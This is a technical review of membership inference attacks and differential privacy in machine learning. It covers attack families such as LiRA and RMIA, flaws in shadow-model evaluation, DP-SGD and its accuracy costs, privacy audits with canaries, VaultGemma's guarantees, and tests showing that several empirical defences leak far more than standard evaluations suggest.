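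*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) explains the pattern by showing that the two attacks are ends of one family of likelihood-ratio tests. RMIA with γ = 1 is equivalent to the simplest test, which estimates one typical value for each record from all the shadow models together, and LiRA is the most detailed. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, the simpler tests generally found more members at low FPR with eight shadow models, and the more detailed ones found more with 254. The order reversed at around 32 to 64 shadow models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues, however, didn't find LiRA ahead with 254 models. Brännvall fixed γ at 1, which may explain part of the difference.

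Brännvall also proposes a fix for LiRA called BaVarIA. It combines each record's own variance with the overall variance, and gives the record's variance more weight as the number of shadow models grows. In the offline setting, BaVarIA outperformed LiRA on 10 of the 12 combinations.

### How the ranking depends on the test

A benchmark by Chen and colleagues shows how much a ranking of attacks depends on the evaluator's choices. It has two modes. In audit mode, the evaluator knows the true members and uses them to choose the best settings for each attack, mainly its threshold. The result estimates how much the model could leak under that attack. In attack mode, the evaluator must choose the settings using separate data and shadow models, as an outsider would.

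The benchmark has three metrics. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally. TPR at 0.1% FPR suits an attacker who wants to be sure of each accusation. The true-negative rate (TNR) at a false-negative rate (FNR) of 0.1% suits a copyright owner searching for works in a training set. It measures the share of non-members the search can rule out while still catching 99.9% of members.

These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, in audit mode except where marked:

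| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy, attack mode (%) | TPR at 0.1% FPR (%) | TNR at 0.1% FNR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric MIA | 81.97 | 80.25 | 8.92 | 60.71 |
| Quantile MIA | 80.53 | 80.53 | 0.24 | 47.38 |
| RMIA | 75.26 | 74.25 | 9.44 | 47.90 |
| LiRA | 74.15 | 67.45 | 2.50 | 1.96 |
| Merlin | 56.51 | 56.36 | 1.53 | 0.00 |

Metric MIA compares a measure of the model's confidence, here a modified form of entropy, with a separate threshold for each class. Quantile MIA trains another model to predict the score each record would have if it were a non-member. Merlin adds small random changes to the input and checks whether the loss rises.

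Quantile MIA is the most accurate attack in attack mode but the worst at identifying members with few false positives. RMIA is the best at this but third in accuracy. The choice of mode matters less here, but on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Metric MIA's accuracy fell from 63.04% in audit mode to 56.14% in attack mode.

The paper concludes that RMIA is the strongest attack at low FPR, but its results support this only for some models. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%, RMIA found no members and LiRA found the most, 1.38%. LiRA's weak results elsewhere are also hard to generalise because the benchmark trains only five shadow models, far fewer than LiRA needs to work well.

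How effective a defence appears can depend on the attack used to test it. When Chen and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 model with DP-SGD, LiRA's accuracy fell from 74.15% to 52.01%, close to guessing, while Metric MIA still reached 70.34%. An evaluator who ran only LiRA with five shadow models would have concluded that DP-SGD removed almost all of the leak.

### A finite pool of data inflates the result

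Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, found two statistical faults in the usual way of testing with shadow models. One is that the models' training sets overlap. In theory, each model has a fresh training set from the whole population, but evaluators draw every set from one pool, often taking half of it each time. Two such sets share about half their records, so the models resemble each other more than they should, and their scores for a given record vary too little.

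If each training set has N records from a pool of N₊, the variance shrinks by a factor f:

f = 1 − N / N₊

For one record, with normally distributed scores, the AUC over repeated training runs is

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fraction in brackets is truly 1, the AUC is 0.84. Sampling half the pool halves both variances and multiplies the fraction by √2, so the estimated AUC is 0.92. Sampling a tenth of the pool would give 0.85.

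This error doesn't cancel out when an evaluator compares a defended model with its baseline. By the same formula, a defence that lowered the true AUC from 0.84 to 0.54 would appear to lower it from 0.92 to 0.56, which overstates its benefit.

The simple correction divides the estimated variances by f. To correct a ROC curve, the evaluator must also spread out the target models' scores, because those models come from the same pool. This step moves each score away from the average of its true group, members or non-members. A real attacker doesn't know the true groups, so the step is possible only in an evaluation.

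Dividing by f can overcorrect, because some variation, such as that from random starting weights, has nothing to do with the pool. Jälkö and colleagues therefore split the variance into two parts:

observed variance = f × (variance from the data) + (remaining variance)

Training shadow models at two sampling fractions gives two values of f, which is enough to estimate both parts and correct only the first. On PatchCamelyon, a set of medical images, both corrections brought the average AUC close to a reference that drew on the full population. On Adult, a set of census records, the simple correction gave values too low at high sampling fractions, and the two-part version was generally closer. The simple correction needs no extra training, and the researchers recommend it as a minimum.

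### One threshold treats records differently

The other fault comes from pooling scores. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% for one record would take thousands of models trained without it, so evaluators usually combine the scores of many records and models and set a single threshold. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the resulting FPR is the average of the records' individual FPRs, which may differ widely. An overall FPR of 1% could mean that one record in ten has an FPR of 10% and the other nine have zero. The TPR then combines results for records tested at low and high FPRs, which can change which defence looks more private.

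Their solution rescales each record's score before pooling:

rescaled score = ± (φ − μ_out) / σ_out

The sign is positive if membership raises the record's average score and negative if it lowers it. If the scores are normally distributed, every record's non-member scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 after rescaling, so a single threshold gives every record the same FPR. A threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%, and 3.09 gives 0.1%. Offline LiRA already makes an equivalent adjustment. When σ_in and σ_out differ, the rescaled test is no longer the best possible, but its FPR is still correct.

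To check this, Jälkö and colleagues used 4,096 shadow models to measure each record's TPR separately at an FPR of 1%, then averaged the results. Ordinary pooling overestimated that average, but pooling the rescaled scores came close to it with only 64 models. Because this is still an average, the most exposed record may be at far greater risk.

### Cheaper tests

Several methods from 2026 avoid training shadow models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) replaces the shadow models with neighbours, which are pictures similar to the one being tested. LiRA queries many models with one picture to learn how a model responds when it hasn't trained on that picture. The neighbour test instead queries the target model with many neighbours that weren't in its training set, and fits the "out" distribution to their scores. The neighbours come from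 the test set or from an image generator that makes variations of the original. Neighbours that are too similar to a memorised picture score like members, while those that are too different reveal little about it. Scoring the neighbours on an early saved version of the model helps, because that version has memorised less.

The method was tested on canaries, which are records inserted into the training data to stand in for the most exposed ones, in this case 500 pictures with deliberately wrong labels. The table gives the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 for an earlier method without shadow models, the strongest version of the neighbour test, and offline LiRA. RelaxLoss is a defence that keeps the training loss from falling too low.

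| Defence | Earlier method (%) | Neighbour test (%) | LiRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.38 | 84.98 | 97.03 |
| RelaxLoss | 1.06 | 21.45 | 69.24 |
| DP-SGD | 0.65 | 2.51 | 12.21 |

The neighbour test nearly matches LiRA on the undefended model but loses most of its power on the defended ones. DP-SGD cut the TPR by a factor of 34 when measured with the neighbour test, but only by a factor of 8 when measured with LiRA, so a test that takes little compute can make a defence look better than it is. The comparison also favours the neighbour test, because Rita and colleagues report its best result over several generator settings and choose the early version that reveals the most leakage.

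Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, rank records by risk using one trained model. Their score combines how badly the model fits a record with the record's leverage, a measure of how unusual it is and how strongly it pulls the model towards itself. In linear regression, with prediction error e and leverage h, one version is:

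risk score = 2e²h / (1 − h)

For neural networks, a similar score is calculated from the last layer only, which was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the 200 shadow models used for LiRA. The top 5% of records ranked by this score included about 90% of the 1% most vulnerable to LiRA on BloodMNIST (blood-cell images), 63% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on CIFAR-100. A random ranking would capture 5%. For a language model with only its final layer trained, the figure was 8%, slightly worse than ranking by loss alone. The ranking also agrees less closely with RMIA's than with LiRA's. The method produces no TPR or FPR, so its main use is to shortlist records for a test that needs more computation.

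*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) addresses the case where an outside auditor has only a finished model, some records known to be in its training data and others known not to be. If the known members are older news articles and the non-members are newer ones, an attack may separate them by date and appear to detect membership. The paper offers two corrections. One allows for the overall difference between the two sets, but it is conservative and may miss some real leakage. The other adjusts the guess for each record and gives sharper estimates.

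## What does a mathematical guarantee of privacy cost in performance?

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks not yet invented. The limit follows from a proof about the training procedure, which for neural networks is usually DP-SGD. Training this way can greatly reduce accuracy.

### The definition and its limits on attacks

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

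Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. The second parameter, δ, allows a small chance that the limit set by ε fails. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record out of a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and a δ of about one in a million. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could affect the result, and the model could learn nothing from its data.

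The limits on membership inference follow in two steps. Let D contain a particular record, let D′ be the same data without it, and let S be all the models for which an attack guesses "member". Training on D gives a model in S with a probability equal to the attack's true-positive rate, and training on D′ does so with a probability equal to its false-positive rate. The definition therefore gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

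The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped and with "non-member" as the guess, so 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. Rearranged, this is

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR)

*UniAud* (2025), which proposes a way of testing private training, gives the same pair of limits in terms of an attack's two error rates. An attack must satisfy both, so the lower one applies. Ignoring δ, they come to:

| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR (%) | Highest TPR at 1% FPR (%) | Highest advantage (%) |
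|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.72 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 7.39 | 76.2 |
| 4 | 5.46 | 54.60 | 96.4 |
| 8 | 99.97 | 99.97 | 99.9 |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the first limit is above 100% and only the second applies. The second barely restricts the attack, which could still identify up to 99.97% of members. At ε = 1, an attack can have an advantage of up to 46%, or an accuracy of up to 73%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it can identify at most 0.27% of members.

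These limits apply to each record separately, so the most exposed record has the same protection as the average one. They hold even if the attacker has the model's weights and all the other training records. They also hold whatever anyone later does with the model, as long as nobody uses the private data again.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients of a random batch of examples and uses the average to update the weights. A single unusual example can have a large effect on that average. DP-SGD changes the step:

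1. Draw a random batch, giving every training example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate the gradient of each example separately. If it is longer than a threshold C, clip it by shrinking it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size B and update the weights.

After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size.

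Clipping reduces accuracy because it distorts the average gradient. Unusual and badly fitted examples have the longest gradients and so lose the most influence, including some that the model could learn only by memorising them. Raising the clipping threshold, C, preserves more of their influence but increases the noise in proportion. Some versions of DP-SGD avoid choosing C by rescaling every gradient to the same length.

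The effect of the noise depends on the batch size. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the noise-batch ratio, which is σ/B when C is 1, as its main guide to how well a private model will learn. Model size also matters, because every weight receives noise. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the noise in a layer grows with the square root of the layer's width, while the clipped gradient stays about the same size. Making every layer four times as wide therefore doubles the noise relative to the clipped gradient.

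VaultGemma, a private language model from Google with about a billion weights, shows why large batches help. Google trained it with a σ of 0.614 and an average batch size, B, of 517,989 pieces of text. The length of the noise is roughly σ√(number of weights)/B times the maximum length of the averaged gradient, or about 4% of that maximum. With the same σ and a batch size of 1,024, the noise would be about 19 times the maximum. Training can still make progress, because noise from different steps partly cancels out, but it is slower and the resulting model is less accurate.

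Larger batches take more computation. They also include each example more often, so keeping the same ε requires a somewhat larger σ. McKenna's group found that increasing the batch size brings diminishing returns unless ε or the number of records also rises.

More steps let the model learn more, but each step uses private data again and adds to the total ε. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, compare several ways of calculating that total. The simplest adds up the ε of every step, so 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01 give a total of 10. A tighter formula, called advanced composition, allows a small extra δ and gives a much lower total for k steps:

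total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For the same 1,000 steps and an extra δ of 0.00001, this is about 1.6. More recent methods give even tighter bounds. The choice of formula does not change how private a given training run is, because that depends on the noise. But Jayaraman and Evans point out that a developer with a fixed target for ε can use a tighter formula to justify adding less noise.

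A strong privacy guarantee greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 summary in which the best accuracy with a strong guarantee (an ε of about 1) was 60%. Getting above 80% took an ε of about 8, which gives almost no guarantee against membership inference. The best non-private models exceed 99%, about 39 points above the best result with a strong guarantee.

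The measured loss in performance also depends on how well the developer sets up the private training. Khalil and colleagues' DP-SGD model for CIFAR-10, with an ε of 4.95, was only about as accurate as the best published one with an ε of 1.

### What counts as one record

A developer who reports ε must also say what unit it protects, such as a photograph, a stretch of text or everything one user contributed. If a person contributes k records, applying the definition k times guarantees only kε for that person as a whole, with a larger δ. An ε of 1 for each photograph becomes an ε of 20 for someone with 20 photographs, which offers no useful protection against an attacker trying to learn whether that person's photographs were in the training set.

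VaultGemma's guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw it, but the model can generally repeat a fact that appears in many sequences. They recommend protecting each user's data as a whole when it is clear which data belong to whom.

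Repeated documents weaken the guarantee in the same way. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, the sampling could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a document that fills one sequence and appears seven times, the limit on privacy loss, ε, rises from 2 to 14.

Papers also define neighbouring datasets differently. Some treat two datasets as neighbours if they differ by adding or removing one record, and others if they differ by replacing one record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so the same procedure can have up to twice the ε under the replacement definition. Modi and colleagues use the add-or-remove definition because it gives the tightest analysis of DP-SGD.

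### Tuning also spends privacy

Developers usually train many models to choose the learning rate, the number of steps and other settings. If they use private data for these trial runs, the chosen settings depend on the private records, and each run adds to the total ε. By simple addition, choosing the best of 20 runs with an ε of 1 each gives a total of 20. A tighter analysis may lower that figure, but a paper that counts only the final run overstates its model's privacy. Trial runs on public data don't add to ε, though the best settings may differ between datasets.

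Tuning on smaller models saves computation, but the results don't transfer directly to larger models under DP-SGD. Noise grows relative to the gradient as a model gets wider, so a learning rate that suits a narrow model can be wrong for a wide one. Wang and colleagues solve this by adjusting the noise and clipping so that every layer has the same ratio of noise to signal in both models. In tests on image and language models, learning rates from the small models did as well as or better than individually tuned ones. A narrower model needs a larger σ to match the ratio, so with the same batch size and number of steps, each trial run also has a lower ε than a full-sized run would. Trial runs on private data still count towards the total privacy loss.

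### What attacks achieve and what ε permits

Early work on private deep learning often chose whatever ε gave acceptable accuracy. Jayaraman and Evans surveyed earlier papers and found values as high as 369,200. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks with different values of ε and ran membership attacks on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, measuring leakage as the attacker's advantage. The measured leakage was far below what ε allowed. In the settings with acceptable accuracy, the guarantees were essentially meaningless, but the attacks still revealed relatively little.

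Jayaraman and Evans first wrote in their abstract that settings with limited accuracy loss "provide little effective privacy". They later revised it to say that such settings provide meaningless guarantees, which is a weaker conclusion because a model may leak much less than its guarantee allows.

Part of the gap comes from the cited theoretical limit, which caps the attacker's advantage at e^ε − 1. This cap is above 100% for any ε over 0.69, whereas the two inequalities together cap the advantage at 46% when ε is 1. The rest of the gap may exist because the attacks were weak, the proof overestimated the leak, or ordinary records are much less exposed than the worst case the proof covers.

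### Turning an attack into a lower bound

Auditing uses attacks to find a lower bound on ε. The auditor trains many models, half of them with a canary and half without, and runs a membership attack on each. The two limits on the attack then become limits on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) and ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR))

Suppose an attack on 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 trained without it has a true-positive rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Ignoring δ, the first formula gives a lower bound on ε of ln(8), or about 2.1, and the second gives 0.5. The measured rates could be off by chance, so auditors use the lower end of a confidence interval for the true-positive rate and the upper end for the false-positive rate. With 95% intervals, the larger bound falls from 2.1 to about 1.7. If the developer had claimed an ε of 1, the audit would be strong evidence that the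 claim was false. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) uses this comparison to test claimed guarantees, which can fail because of a programming error or a faulty proof.

The number of training runs limits the lower bound on ε that such an audit can establish. Even an attack that made no mistakes on those 2,000 models would give a lower bound of only about 5.6, because the confidence interval would still include false-positive rates of up to 0.37%.

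An early paper, *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, tested DP-SGD with deliberately corrupted training records. Later audits came much closer to the proven ε. Modi and colleagues report that audits have found lower bounds within about 30% of it under a range of assumptions about the attacker. The first of these audits let the attacker directly control the gradients of a canary (a record planted for the test), which is rarely possible in practice. Some later ones used only a planted image and the final model. The proof is therefore nearly tight for canaries like these, and most of the gap that Jayaraman and Evans saw must have come from their attacks and choice of records.

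A low audit result is harder to interpret. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that discards outlying records during training, and proved that it leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged. The filter reduced accuracy negligibly, and a wide set of audits gave a lower bound on ε close to zero. Canaries, the records that the audits rely on, are usually outliers, so the filter may just be removing them. However, the filter still lowered the audit result when the researchers used canaries designed to get past it. They conclude that either the filtered training is more private than the theory predicts or the audits miss some of the leakage.

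### Audits from a single training run

Training thousands of models takes too much compute for large networks. An auditor can instead train one model, tossing a coin to decide whether to include each of many canaries in the training data, and then guess which ones were included. Each canary serves as a separate trial. Early versions of this method gave lower bounds well below the proven ε. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) notes that the cause of the gap was unclear and proposes a more precise statistical model to close it. Stronger attacks also help. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used one to raise the lower bound by up to three times in some settings.

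*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the gap to earlier methods reducing each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess, which discards information. Its auditor sees the noisy gradient at every step and measures how far that gradient points in the direction of the canary's own gradient. The canary's score is the sum of these measurements over T steps, divided by √T. The score is roughly normal, with mean 0 if the canary is absent and mean √T × qC if it is present and each batch includes it with probability q. The auditor fits a normal distribution to each group of scores and calculates ε from the difference between the two distributions.

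On a CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 8, this method found a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. If ε were 3.3, no attack could have a true-positive rate above 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while an ε of 6.7 would allow up to 81%. Treating the weakest audit's result as an estimate of the model's privacy would therefore badly underestimate the possible leakage.

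The figure of 6.7 also depends on conditions that favour the auditor, who sees every training step and uses artificial canaries whose gradients always reach the clipping threshold. The method assumes that other examples' gradients do not point in the canary's direction, which Agrawal and colleagues checked in their experiments. An outside auditor with only the finished model could not use this method.

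### How private language models scale

Researchers use scaling laws to predict how the performance of non-private language models changes with the amount of computation, and how best to divide that computation between a larger model and more training. McKenna and colleagues worked out similar laws for private training. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million weights and with 18 levels of noise. They used the results to estimate the loss for many combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps.

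With the same computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best non-private one. At 10²² arithmetic operations, it has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The computation saved by using a smaller model goes into larger batches and more training. Non-private models usually need about 20 training tokens per weight, while private models with an ε between 1 and 10 do best with roughly 1,000 to 100,000.

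More computation eventually stops helping. With 100 million people contributing one sequence each and an ε of 1, the loss stops improving at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights. Reducing the loss further requires more people's data or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

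Relaxing the guarantee does not quickly remove the performance loss. An ε of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, although DP-SGD at such values can still serve as an empirical defence. Yet the best ratio of tokens to weights at that ε was closer to the best ratio at ε = 1 than to the best ratio for non-private training.

Evaluators often measure how much privacy reduces performance by fixing the model and training schedule and varying only ε. This can exaggerate the reduction if the fixed settings were chosen for non-private training. When McKenna and colleagues tried this method with a model close to the size that non-private scaling laws recommend, the model performed very poorly at most values of ε. The best private configurations needed 5 to 100 times less computation than the baselines for similar performance.

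All the experiments used batches of 1,024, so the estimates for larger batches assume that batch size affects the loss mainly through the noise-batch ratio.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open language model trained from the start with differential privacy. The model has about a billion weights, and its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence. Under this guarantee, no attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify more than 0.74% of the training sequences.

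The developers used an updated version of the scaling laws to plan the training, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Each step used about 518,000 sequences, and in total the model processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight, from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens.

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of similar size, and with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. The benchmark names below follow Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*. All scores are percentages.

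| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
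| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 on every benchmark, by 3 points on SocialIQA and by 28.5 on TriviaQA. Some of the smaller gaps understate the loss. ARC-C questions usually have four options, so VaultGemma's 26.45% is barely better than guessing, and its BoolQ score is about what a model would get by always answering "yes". Rare facts may appear in too few sequences for a private model to learn them, which would explain the large gap in general knowledge.

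Sinha and McKenna describe the model's performance as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The table partly supports this, but GPT-2 scores well above the model on HellaSwag. GPT-2 even outscores Gemma 3 on ARC-C, which is surprising given its much lower ARC-E score and may be an error.

Gemma 3 also differs from VaultGemma in more than privacy, so it is not a true undefended baseline. VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older training recipe, so some of the performance gap may come from improvements in Gemma 3. Measuring how much privacy alone reduces performance would require a non-private model with the same data and recipe, with its size and training schedule tuned separately.

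The developers also tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They counted exact matches and matches with up to 10% of the text changed. VaultGemma produced none, while every non-private Gemma model they tested had a detectable rate. With no matches in a million samples, the true rate for this kind of prompt is probably below about three in a million. The test covers only verbatim or nearly verbatim text, so it provides little evidence about membership inference, for which the proven limit is more informative.

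VaultGemma was still the standard example of a privately pre-trained language model in 2026. In June, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented it as proof that differential privacy works at production scale. In September, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) used it to study private pre-training and found that VaultGemma makes more false statements than non-private Gemma models.

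Sinha's talk is mainly about a less demanding approach, which starts with an existing model and uses differential privacy only for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on new data. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The original model may already have memorised sensitive text, and private fine-tuning does not remove it, so the VaultGemma developers warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

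## Why can a defence look private and still expose some people?

A defence can score well and still leave a few people with no protection, because even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is usually an average over thousands of records. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five empirical defences, meaning defences whose privacy is supported by tests against attacks rather than by a proof. They focused on the most exposed records and found far more leakage than the usual test had detected.

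### A defence that exposes one person

Aerni and colleagues start with a deliberately absurd defence that they call "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular record, chosen in advance, is in the training set, and 0 otherwise. This is useless as a model. It reveals that record's membership with certainty and nothing about anyone else's. For any attack on a collection D of members and non-members,

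TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

where |D| is the number of records. With 50,000 records and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identifies at most 0.102% of members, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Adding more records brings the two figures even closer, although the exposed person is no safer.

Aerni and colleagues therefore propose reporting the true-positive rate for only the most exposed record. For "name and shame", that rate is 100%, with no false positives.

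### One picture at a time

Real models also expose some records much more than others. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They ran LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, using 64 of the classifiers as shadow models and the other 19,936 as targets. They then summarised the scores in two ways.

Researchers usually measure an attack's success on one target model at a time, using a single threshold for all the pictures. By this measure, the attack identified 4% of members on average at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They can also measure it on one picture at a time, using a threshold set for that picture across all the target models. For each picture, about 10,000 models had trained without it, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows about ten false positives. At that rate, the true-positive rate for the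 most exposed picture was 99.9%.

Few pictures were this exposed, and even among the top 500 the combined rate was only 63%. The pictures at the top of the ranking were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land). Khalil and colleagues similarly found that, in models that were not overfitted, the records furthest from the centre of their class were particularly vulnerable.

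### An affordable version with canaries

Hardly anyone can train 20,000 models to test a defence. Aerni and colleagues replace the search for the most exposed record with canaries, records that they design to be about as exposed as that one:

1. Choose 500 canaries, and put the other 49,500 CIFAR-10 pictures in every training set.
2. Train 64 models with the defence, adding each canary to a random half of them.
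3. Attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models.
4. Pool the guesses about the canaries and report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, and the chosen rate allows 16 of the guesses about non-members to be wrong. Choosing 500 pictures at random would give about 4%, the same as the whole population. The 500 most exposed pictures would give 63%, which still understates the worst case of 99.9% for the single most exposed picture. Pictures with random wrong labels came close to that worst case.

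Wrong labels work well as canaries because a model can't predict them from the rest of the data and has to memorise each one separately. Canaries that resemble one another are less useful. If an evaluator added many pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each picture would stand out less. Canaries should also barely change the model's performance. In the undefended model, 500 wrong labels lowered test accuracy from 94.52% to 94.10%.

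Sharing 49,500 pictures makes the shadow models unusually similar to the target, which could help the attacker. Aerni and colleagues compared this arrangement with the usual one, in which every model trains on a random half of the data, and found a negligible difference. However, Jälkö and colleagues later showed that the usual arrangement can itself inflate leakage, so the comparison doesn't rule out some overestimation. They also point out that real records may be more or less exposed than the canaries that represent them.

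### Five defences under two tests

Aerni and colleagues tested four published defences and self-supervised learning, a training method not designed as a defence. They left out some well-known defences, including MemGuard, that earlier work had defeated. For defences with adjustable privacy settings, they chose the most private settings that kept test accuracy at 88% or more.

The table gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The usual test runs LiRA on ordinary pictures. The stronger test uses canaries suited to each defence and, where necessary, an attack adapted to it. SimCLR and MoCo are two versions of self-supervised learning. Accuracy was measured on the models trained with canaries.

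| Defence | Test accuracy (%) | Usual test (%) | Stronger test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.10 | 13.4 | 100.0 |
| HAMP | 88.00 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
| RelaxLoss | 88.60 | 2.2 | 74.1 |
| SELENA | 92.88 | 6.8 | 52.7 |
| Data-free distillation | 91.84 | 1.3 | 72.2 |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.11 | 5.8 | 40.6 |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.41 | 2.0 | 65.0 |

The ranking of defences changes almost completely between the usual test and the stronger one. Data-free distillation goes from leaking least to leaking second most, SELENA moves from last place to third, and SimCLR moves from fifth to second.

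RelaxLoss sets a target for the training loss. When a batch's average loss falls below the target, the next training step raises it again, to keep members from having conspicuously low losses. Aerni and colleagues tested this defence with standard LiRA and changed only the records they targeted, from ordinary pictures to mislabelled ones. The attack's success rate rose from 2.2% to 74.1%. Because the loss target applies only to the average, the model may still memorise a few unusual records in each batch.

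**Data-free distillation** first trains a "teacher" model on the private data. A generator then produces synthetic pictures, and a "student" model is trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs on them. Only the student is released, and it is never trained on the private pictures. Some earlier papers argued that the method was private because the synthetic pictures did not look like the real ones. Aerni and colleagues knew of no earlier test of the method with membership inference. Using mislabelled canaries and, again, ordinary LiRA, they measured a rate of 72.2%. Information about individual wrong labels must therefore reach the student through the teacher's outputs, though they did not establish how.

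HAMP trains the model to make less confident predictions, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones, keeping only the order of the classes. LiRA depends on confidence, so its low result may show only that HAMP hides the signal LiRA uses. The adaptive attack ignores the scores and checks whether the model still labels a picture correctly after slight changes to it. This nearly tripled the true-positive rate on ordinary pictures, and using mislabelled canaries raised it to 28.5%.

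HAMP leaks least of the five under the stronger test, but this may be partly because the attack is weak. When Aerni and colleagues removed the random scores and ran LiRA on the canaries, the rate was more than twice as high. They suspect that an attack that uses only labels but more computation could match this higher rate, in which case HAMP would leak more than SELENA.

**SELENA** trains 25 sub-models on overlapping parts of the data. For each training picture, it collects predictions only from sub-models that did not train on that picture, and the final model learns from these predictions. Someone who queries only one picture provably cannot learn from the sub-models' combined prediction whether that picture was in the training data.

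The proof does not cover leaks about one picture through another. Suppose the training data contain a bird mislabelled "airplane" and a nearly identical bird with the correct label. When SELENA collects predictions for the second bird, some come from sub-models that trained on the first and learned its wrong label. The final model then learns the wrong label too. The rate was 13.8% with mislabelled canaries alone and rose to 52.7% when each had such a duplicate.

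The rate stayed near 50% because each duplicate was in the training data only half the time. It reached 99.7% when the duplicates were always present, although an attacker would probably have to plant them. Aerni and colleagues found mislabelled pictures with near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, which SELENA's developers had considered unlikely. One is a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane". The 52.7% rate therefore applies to records that are rare but do exist.

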